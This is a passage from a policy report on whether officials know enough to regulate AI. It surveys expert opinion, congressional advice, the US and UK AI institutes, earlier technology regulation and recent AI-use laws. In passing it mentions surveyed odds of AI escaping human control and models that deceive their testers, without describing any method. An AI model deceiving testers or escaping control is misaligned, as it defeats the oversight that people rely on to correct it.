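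These specialists still disagreed about AI despite their greater familiarity with it. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%. While 38% wanted an even balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory rules, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that respondents split between rules for the whole economy, rules for each sector and a mixture.

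The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed a broader foreign policy elite at about the same time. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from members of CFR and of its partner institutes abroad. Only 12% of those who named their sector worked in national government. Of the respondents, 73% rated themselves as familiar with international relations and 39% with technical developments in AI.

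In CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, only 5% of respondents expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to have kept pace with AI by 2035. The question covered institutions "in different countries", so this is a forecast about the world, made mostly by North Americans who do not consider themselves technical experts. The results page instead words this as a judgement on the present, with 5% believing that institutions "were keeping pace". The forecast is still bleak, and respondents named regulatory capture by AI companies among their main concerns.

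The other institute's press summary contains a similar mistake. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is instead the median probability that respondents gave for that outcome. Busy officials read summaries, so even those who follow the evidence conscientiously can be wrong about what a survey found.

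### Where Congress gets its advice

From 1972 until the mid-1990s, Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment. Committee leaders asked for studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced some 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Republicans led by Newt Gingrich closed it as part of a drive for smaller government. The office then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

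Congress has partly replaced its former Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing" but not equivalent to the old office. Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release.

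Fellowships supply some of the missing expertise. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff. Its AI policy director, Samuel Hammond, says people in Congress increasingly come to him with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Critics say such programmes often have ties to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do good on the whole, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

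AI companies provide much of the rest through briefings and lobbying. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million, though Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects besides AI. The total is about half of the roughly $100 million a year that Hammond's colleague Zach Graves thinks a modern technology office would cost. A company briefing can be accurate and still mislead by what it leaves out. Nvidia's engineers, for instance, understand chips as well as anyone, but Congress needs advice on whether to restrict chip sales, and Nvidia makes its money from those sales.

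### Two government institutes

Governments can also hire their own experts to examine AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete for technical staff. The institute also publishes reports on some of the things that go wrong, including one on 4 August 2026 about a security incident that summer.

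Its American counterpart had a much worse year. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its operating budget at $15 million, less than Meta alone spent on lobbying. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that it could use more money. In March the centre was still inviting AI experts to express interest (Smith, 2026).

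Its leadership then changed twice in three months. The administration had planned to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as director but dropped the idea in April, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took the post instead and resigned in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. The head of the centre's parent agency became acting director.

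In June, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Budd, 2026). If the reports were right, the executive branch might lose nothing, since it could still read the results in private, but Congress and the states would lose one of the few sources of information on frontier models that is independent of the companies. Expertise is also uneven within the government. In April, for example, the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos model when only about 40 organisations had access to it.

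### How ignorance turns into a bad rule

A legislator who does not understand AI can still vote for a good law if someone else drafted it well. Not understanding AI causes harm at particular points in the drafting.

Officials need to understand AI to define what a bill covers. Suppose a legislature wants to protect patients from bad medical advice given by AI, and its bill covers any software that learns from data. The bill would also cover a program that predicts how many patients will miss their appointments. If the drafters narrow it to "medical AI", it may miss the general-purpose chatbot that most patients ask. Terms like "bias" also need defining. In 2019 the sponsors of a bill in Idaho wanted proof that the software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias, but statisticians have several definitions of bias, and a tool usually can't be free of bias under all of them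 at once. After objections that included doubts about whether anyone could carry out such a test, legislators dropped the requirement and kept one for openness about how the tools work.

Nobody can measure directly how dangerous a model is, so drafters choose a countable proxy that seems to track danger, such as the number of users or the amount of computation used in training, which is the basis for compute thresholds. A proxy stops working when it no longer tracks danger. Officials who know why it was chosen are more likely to notice when engineers find a way around it than officials who copied the number from another country's law.

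Officials who can't judge these choices themselves have to rely on advice, and the people who know the most often have a stake in the decision. In Idaho, one of the bill's strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, whose members' business the software threatened to replace. The coalition's argument for openness may have been sound, but a legislator without independent advice had no easy way to tell. The same problem can arise with companies that build frontier AI, which have far more expertise to offer than bail agents do.

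### Would more knowledge fix it?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) thinks that teaching officials more about AI, or hiring people who already understand it, would not fix most technology laws. He relies partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that good central decisions require "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, much of it is out of date by the time anyone collects it, and no expert body can gather it all. Dickinson concludes that legislators who write special rules for AI are guessing how it will develop, and that courts should mostly apply existing law on harm, fraud and contracts as cases arise.

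Hayek's argument is strong where knowledge about AI is scattered. No ministry can know what every clinic, school and small business does with a chatbot, so detailed rules about use will often fit badly. But a few companies hold most of the knowledge about how unreleased frontier models behave, and inspectors can demand to see it. Better-informed officials would therefore do more good overseeing a handful of developers than directing millions of users. Officials also need research on whether the next generation of models will stay under control, because nobody yet knows and so neither markets nor briefings can tell them.

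Leaving matters to the courts has its own knowledge problem, because a judge learns the facts of a case only after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

Dickinson's other main objection is regulatory capture, which technical knowledge alone would not cure. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Mancur Olson had already explained why industry lobbying succeeds. If a rule earns one company $100 million and costs 100 million people $2 each, the country loses $100 million overall. But the company will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly anyone will give up an evening to save $2. An official may understand all this and still give in to the lobbyists.

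An agency that can't evaluate a technology is easier for industry to capture, because it has to rely on the industry's experts. Hiring its own experts carries some of the same risk, since most people with hands-on experience of frontier models gained it at the companies that build them, and many could return there for several times a government salary. An agency needs some of these people to know enough about AI, but it may adopt the companies' views if it hires no one else.

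Capture is also a weaker argument for having no rules than Dickinson suggests. Companies that would profit from having no rules can lobby for that too, and some do, so the better-organised side will have lobbied officials whether or not they write a law.

Making good policy also takes more than technical knowledge. An engineer who understands why a model deceives its testers may not know whether a licensing office could recruit inspectors, whether courts would uphold its decisions, or how rivals abroad would respond. AI researchers lack this expertise, just as most of CFR's foreign policy experts lacked expertise in AI. Putting researchers in charge would not end the argument about how fast AI should advance, since in 2023 about as many of them wanted faster progress as wanted slower.

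Expertise would help officials most in carrying out a policy, as the invented example in the previous section shows. In that example, there was a 40% chance that fast progress was dangerous, so a pause was worth attempting only if the government had at least a 60% chance of carrying it out well. Good technical staff could raise that second chance considerably by choosing a better definition or noticing odd test results from a company. They could do much less to settle whether fast progress was dangerous, because people who know far more about AI than any civil servant still disagree about it.

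### Legislators who delegate

Defenders of ordinary government can reply that legislators have never needed to master the subjects they legislate on. Few members of Congress could certify an aircraft or judge a drug trial. Congress sets the aims, assigns an agency to work out the details, and calls the agency's head to a hearing when something goes wrong.

Legislators also delegate to one another. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment testing whether briefings changed legislators' positions. Zelizer, working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators briefings on four of them, chosen at random. The Niskanen Center's summary of this line of research reports that legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change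 their minds. Members with a scientific education often become trusted sources for the rest, according to Rutgers (2024). A legislature may therefore need only a few members who understand AI well, provided the others know who they are. In Congress, Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, is an obvious candidate.

Legislators can also take cues from people outside the legislature. Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators whom they would listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on specific questions of ethics or competitiveness both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics. In 2021 Colorado passed a bill on AI in insurance along party lines after hearings with no academic witnesses. A year later, six academics testified for a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes.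 The survey answers make it plausible that the academics' testimony won those votes, but comparing two bills on different subjects can't show that it did.

Delegation works only if the delegate is competent and reasonably independent, and if legislators can find out when it isn't. For frontier AI in the United States, the natural delegate is CAISI, which in July 2026 had a small budget and an acting director. Even a well-funded agency can be slow. Dickinson points out that procedural requirements have made American agencies reluctant to write or update formal rules, so they turn to informal guidance, which is quicker but gives the public less say. Even legislators who know little about computers must still decide how much risk people should accept in return for faster cures, because an agency's engineers can't make that choice for them.

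Building an agency's expertise takes political support. In the 2021–22 survey, support for increasing the government's AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republican legislators than among Democrats. That gap may have narrowed in Washington. Obernolte and Budd, both Republican members of Congress, and Kratsios, an adviser to a Republican president, all wanted CAISI to have more money or to publish more.

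## How reliably have governments regulated earlier technologies?

Few of the officials who wrote rules for cars, pesticides or power stations could have designed these technologies, so their record is some guide to how well governments regulate things they only partly understand. The most systematic evidence comes from studies that compare regulators' forecasts for a rule with its actual effects.

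### Forecasts and results

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. According to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), the most popular explanation is that regulators underestimate how much innovation will reduce the cost of compliance.

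Innovation only partly explains why rules cost less than expected. Often a rule cost less because it achieved less, either because companies didn't comply or because there was less pollution to remove than officials had thought. In 1976, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited fumes from coke ovens. The industry spent far less than OSHA expected, mainly because many plants never fully complied. Harrington and his co-authors found that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it.

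The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later reviewed 47 federal rules from 1975 to 1996. OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005) counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it:

| Forecast | Benefits | Costs | Benefits relative to costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 19 | 16 | 22 |
| Accurate | 18 | 12 | 11 |
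| Too low | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Not checked | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Nearly half the rules produced smaller benefits relative to their costs than the agency had forecast, and three in ten produced larger ones. For 15 rules, researchers had checked only the benefits or only the costs, and OMB assumed that the agency's forecast of the other was right. Leaving those rules out hardly changes the proportions.

A rule can do less good than predicted and still be worth having. The government overestimated how effective airbags would be at saving lives by a factor of three or more, yet they were still a fairly good investment. But follow-up research found no benefit from three OSHA rules, which covered logging, scaffolding and electric power generation.

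Later reviews found similar results, with some very large errors. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarised 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. One exception was a rule requiring fuel companies to use biofuels. In 2013 the price of the credits they needed, an upper-end measure of the rule's cost, exceeded the EPA's estimate by as much as 1,400%. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70% of them, companies complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected.

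None of this shows what share of rules did more good than harm, which is what an official would most like to know. In *Regulatory policy*, Lutter (2013) examined the studies behind the official reviews and found only five rules, all on vehicle safety, with usable after-the-fact estimates of both costs and benefits. Pesticide bans were the largest group in OMB's sample, but researchers had mostly measured their cost per acre, which doesn't show whether anyone's health improved.

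### Why the reviewed rules are not typical

Researchers study the rules for which they can get data. In the working-paper version of their article, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) say they consulted more than 50 experts, and several recommended rules as clear examples of a bad forecast. The team could find no detailed evidence either way for some of those rules. Of the 25 rules that qualified, eight used market incentives such as tradable permits, though such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Permit prices are public, and economists like studying permits.

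OMB's 47 rules were less than a tenth of the major rules from those years, and OMB calls them a convenience sample. Morgenstern's project tried to avoid an unrepresentative sample by studying whole classes of rules, but the data weren't good enough, so it chose among researchers' proposals instead. According to the OECD's *Ex post evaluation*, only seven of its 38 member countries require periodic evaluation of all their primary laws, and 14 have no such requirement. Where evaluation is optional, politicians may choose which laws to examine.

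Even a careful review of a regulation needs an estimate of what would have happened without it, and that estimate is easy to get wrong. In November 2000 OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, issued a rule on strain injuries and predicted that it would cut them from about 647,000 a year to 517,000 within ten years. Congress repealed the rule four months later, before it took effect, but by 2003 the number had still fallen to 435,000. OMB, the White House budget office, took this as strong evidence that the rule would have been counterproductive, but injuries might have fallen further with the rule, and OSHA had changed how employers record injuries in 2002. Still, if the rule had survived, a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited it with a fall that would have happened anyway.

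Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises official reviews, complains in *How do you know if a regulation worked?* (2026) that too many reviews describe what happened without establishing why. It contrasts them with research on a 2019 ban on most letting-agent fees in England, which used statistical methods to separate the ban's effects from other changes in the rental market. The researchers found that tenants saved £376, while landlords lost £74 and agents £288. These losses offset all but £14 of the tenants' gain, which a review of fees alone would have missed.

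So these studies cannot provide an estimate of *q*, the chance that a government carries out a policy well, which strongly affected the result in the invented example of the pause. But they justify discounting the benefits an agency promises and expecting companies to respond in ways nobody planned for. Individual cases can show more about why a policy succeeded or failed.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed the warning for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers were still arguing about its cause when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

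Governments began limiting CFCs before experts agreed on what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Aircraft measurements soon confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was to blame, and in 1990 and 1992 governments tightened the treaty into a near-total phase-out.

American regulators overestimated the cost in 1986. According to the 1999 paper, they did not foresee that a new coolant, HFC-134a, could replace the CFC used in refrigeration. Nobody could yet make HFC-134a commercially, but by the early 1990s most new American car air conditioners contained it. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, owned patents on promising substitutes and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share, though a company's self-interest does not always make a rule bad.

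The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000 by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole. WMO expects the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the biggest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributed the 2026 hole's size to the weather and said the long-term recovery was still on track.

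The case for the Montreal Protocol depends on what would have happened without it. In a 2009 study, Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing and found that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

The treaty also had a harmful side effect. Some of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, according to Wang's *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (Xinhua, 2026). In 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase down HFCs, which WMO expects will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026).

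### Nuclear power

When American utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the 1960s, officials knew that a meltdown was possible but had almost no accidents from which to estimate its probability, and experts disagreed sharply about how likely one was. In 1975, a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that the risk was very low. Three years later, a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Regulators added many safety requirements during the 1970s, and many more after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979.

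The cost of building nuclear reactors in America rose severalfold, but regulation was only one cause. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules can add to those costs, for instance when an inspector orders changes to a half-built plant, but so can bad management. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus showed in 2016 that costs fell in South Korea, which also regulates its reactors. Growth in American demand for electricity had also slowed, so utilities would have cancelled some reactors regardless of the rules.

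American nuclear power had a good safety record. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and no later accident at an American power reactor has been as serious. Two safety rules also did well in OMB's review. One, which required plants to cope with a loss of electric power, reduced risk slightly more than regulators had forecast. The other, about failures of the emergency shutdown system, cost about half as much as they had expected. Both findings came from the nuclear regulator's evaluations of its own rules.

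The harm came from the fuel that replaced nuclear power. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, a few hundred times the rate for nuclear power. In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut two nuclear plants after regulators had stepped up inspections. Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced almost all the lost electricity, and that average birth weight fell by about 134 grams in the places where coal pollution rose most.

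Nuclear regulators were responsible for radiation but not for coal smoke. Each safety rule could be justified on its own while the rules together pushed utilities towards coal, a more dangerous fuel. Whether the rules did more harm than good overall depends on how many meltdowns they prevented, which nobody knows. An AI policy could fail in the same way if officials counted the accidents it prevented but ignored the harm from whatever people used instead.

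### Encryption

Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Intelligence officials knew how much they learned from reading foreign messages, but most of the evidence was secret. Cryptographers and software companies argued that the mathematics was already public and that weak encryption left ordinary users exposed. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, some of whose members had seen classified material, concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages and recommended looser controls.

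For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption products only if they used short keys, usually of 40 bits. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computing time. Foreign companies sold the stronger encryption that American companies couldn't freely export, and a 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of the restrictions.

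The feared loss of evidence did not appear at first. According to American courts' wiretap statistics for 2000, police encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from reading the messages. But the controls did lasting damage to security. To comply, software makers had built in a weak "export" mode, which many never removed. In 2015, 15 years after the rule was gone, researchers found that attackers could force more than a third of websites with trusted certificates to use this mode.

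Defenders of the export controls on encryption can argue that the controls delayed strong encryption for several years and that the intelligence gained was worth it, but outsiders cannot check this. The publicly known results are poor, mainly because anyone could copy the software and mathematicians abroad could write their own. Export controls on open-weight AI models would have the same weakness. AI chips are physical products and much harder to copy, so the encryption case is weaker evidence about controls on them.

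### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Officials already had more than 20 years' experience with an earlier privacy directive. Critics and supporters disagreed more about how much privacy was worth and how much business the law would prevent than about how the technology worked.

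The most striking estimate of harm from the GDPR comes from Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), who followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. In their model, consumers eventually lose about a third of the value they would have gotten from apps. But the model leaves out the value of privacy, and if some of the apps that left depended on exploiting users' data, their loss was partly what the law intended. The law also covered any app with users in Europe, so the study had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison.

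Privacy also improved in measurable ways. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) found that an online travel company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers, but the remaining ones became easier to track over time. Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones after two years. That reduction benefits people worried about leaks but hurts companies that wanted the data to improve their products.

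Some of the law's effects faded. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, by 15% just after the law took effect. The market also became more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to smaller rivals. By the end of 2018, websites' use of outside suppliers was back to its old level. A researcher who measured only the first month would have overstated both the lasting privacy gain and the lasting harm to competition.

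Nobody has weighed all of the law's benefits against all of its harms, because there is no agreed way to value privacy. Two economists could therefore accept every number above and still disagree about whether the law did more good than harm.

### The biologists' pause

The halt to some recombinant DNA research in the 1970s is the closest precedent for experts slowing their own field. In July 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody had been hurt, and the biologists did not know how likely harm was. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health based guidelines on these recommendations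 in 1976, and later relaxed them as evidence of safety built up.

Critics doubt that the Asilomar meeting is a good model. The organisers invited mostly biologists and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes, so the people with the most to gain from resuming the research also decided which dangers to consider. Hurlbut (2015) argues that Asilomar's reputation encourages the idea that scientists should define a problem before the public gets a say. Some biologists instead thought the response was too cautious. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it as an overreaction.

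The pause was also unusually easy, because it lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field that depended on public grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder once many of the researchers worked for companies. Most people who build frontier AI work for companies. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to agree with Berg, since they asked a government to help.

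### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

The ozone treaty is the clearest success of the five. Scientists could measure the harm, usable substitutes existed, there were few producers, and governments could revise the treaty's terms. AI meets some of these conditions.

Like the technologies that governments have regulated well, frontier AI has few producers, and this is the closest similarity between them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a regulator could inspect every such company in its own country. The similarity weakens once a company releases a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model, and copying defeated the controls on encryption.

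Risks from AI are harder to measure than CFC emissions. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Governments can count some harms from AI, such as break-ins by agents, but they have no equivalent instrument for measuring how close a model is to escaping control. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear power in 1975, when experts were estimating the chance of an accident that had not happened.

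Some uses of AI have substitutes. For example, a hospital that cannot get next year's model could use a narrower diagnostic program. But no other known kind of tool has a frontier model's general ability, and if users turn to a less careful developer's model instead, that substitute may be worse, as coal was when it replaced nuclear power.

Whether governments can revise a rule depends more on how they write it than on the technology. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty, and the recombinant DNA guidelines were easy to loosen. Repealing a rule does not always undo its effects. Some web software still supported the weak encryption mode created to meet US export rules long after the government dropped those rules.

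These five cases are more useful for finding mistakes to avoid than for estimating how likely a policy is to work. They were picked for their different outcomes, so they cannot show how often regulation succeeds, and with four conditions and so few cases, almost any explanation of success will fit. An official could reasonably use them to ask who will be able to copy a restricted model, or what its users will turn to. But one clear success among the five does not mean that a pause has a one-in-five chance of working.

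AI also changes faster than CFCs did. The ozone treaty came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Governments could wait that long partly because CFCs behaved the same way in 1987 as they had in 1974, so the early research still applied.

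## What have laws on the use of AI achieved so far?

Most laws on the use of AI are only a few years old, and some of the best known have never applied to anybody. Researchers have measured how many employers followed New York City's rules on hiring software, and how much code Italian programmers wrote during a ban on ChatGPT. They have done much less to measure whether the laws achieved their aims, such as fairer hiring or better privacy.

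### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 to discourage biased hiring software. Since July 2023, an employer that uses hiring software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's, which just meets the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software scored 0.5 could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking this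 law. Job seekers were supposed to avoid such employers, who would then have a reason to buy fairer software.

Few employers published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Outsiders cannot tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit to be found broke the law or were not covered by it. The law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered.

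Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed bias could lead to a discrimination case costing much more. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8, but that may be because employers with worse results kept theirs private.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. More than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, though not all of that software falls under the law. Many audits also lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. In the example above, suppose another 50 women had applied without giving their sex and none had advanced. The women's true rate would be 40 in 150 and the ratio would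 be 0.53, but the audit would still report 0.8.

The city did little to enforce the law. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department also did not consult the city's own technology office, which had relevant expertise.

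The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described the department as a more aggressive enforcer in general, with more money and staff, but this does not yet show that it enforces Local Law 144 better.

The law created a market for auditors and made some information public. Its effect on discrimination is unknown, and Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes that effect impossible to determine. The law may also have done some harm, because early news reports described it as requiring companies to prove their software was free of bias. An applicant who believed that would trust the software more than the audits justify.

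### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. A fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and the authority thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI explained its use of data more fully, gave Europeans a way to object to that use and added an age check. OpenAI made real concessions, although nobody has measured how much privacy they protected.

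The harm from the ban is easier to study, because the ban began suddenly and applied in one country. Three papers use data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each measures the change in Italian programmers' activity and subtracts the change among programmers in other European countries, which serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the ban.

| Study | Programmers | Period | Main result |
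|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Over 8,000 | Two working days before and after | Software releases fell by about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and after | No overall change for experienced programmers, more output from the less experienced |
| Bonabi and colleagues (2025) | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

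The 50% figure in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is less dramatic than it looks. It covers only releases (finished versions of a program) by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of making a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4%. Broader measures of their output showed no clear drop, and releases recovered within days.

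The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong in 2023. The economists cite a study in which it gave incorrect answers to 52% of 517 programming questions, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

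Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their data, novices' productivity gained most from access to ChatGPT, and programmers took up fewer new programming languages during the ban. They argue that four days is too short to study because programmers write, test and revise code over weeks. That criticism is fair, and their longer period suits a month-long ban better. But it also includes more of the other events in Italy that spring, and with only one country under a ban, no study can fully separate the ban's effects from theirs. All three papers count programmers' actions, not the value of the software, and GitHub's own AI coding assistant stayed available throughout.

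Some Italians got around the ban. The 2023 paper found more searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and more use of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. The 2024 paper describes its evidence of such workarounds as tentative, and Bonabi and colleagues think these were too rare to affect their results. If workarounds were common, the ban harmed programmers less than a complete loss of ChatGPT would have, but it also protected less data.

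The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million. It accused the company of, among other things, failing to report the data breach and training models without a proven legal basis (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because Italy lacked jurisdiction, not because it found OpenAI innocent. The emergency order had led to changes in a month, while the formal case took three years and ended with no penalty.

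### Bans in schools

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Neither district had much research to rely on. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) reported that Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 studies, about 3%, that could test cause and effect.

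Those 52 studies suggest that students generally learn more when AI gives them explanations or practice than when it does the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and did not measurably lower exam scores.

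A ban on every use therefore stops helpful uses along with harmful ones. It may not stop the harmful ones, because a student at home can still ask a chatbot to write an essay. But a district can't easily supervise how hundreds of thousands of children use a chatbot, and a ban is simpler to explain to teachers than a list of approved uses.

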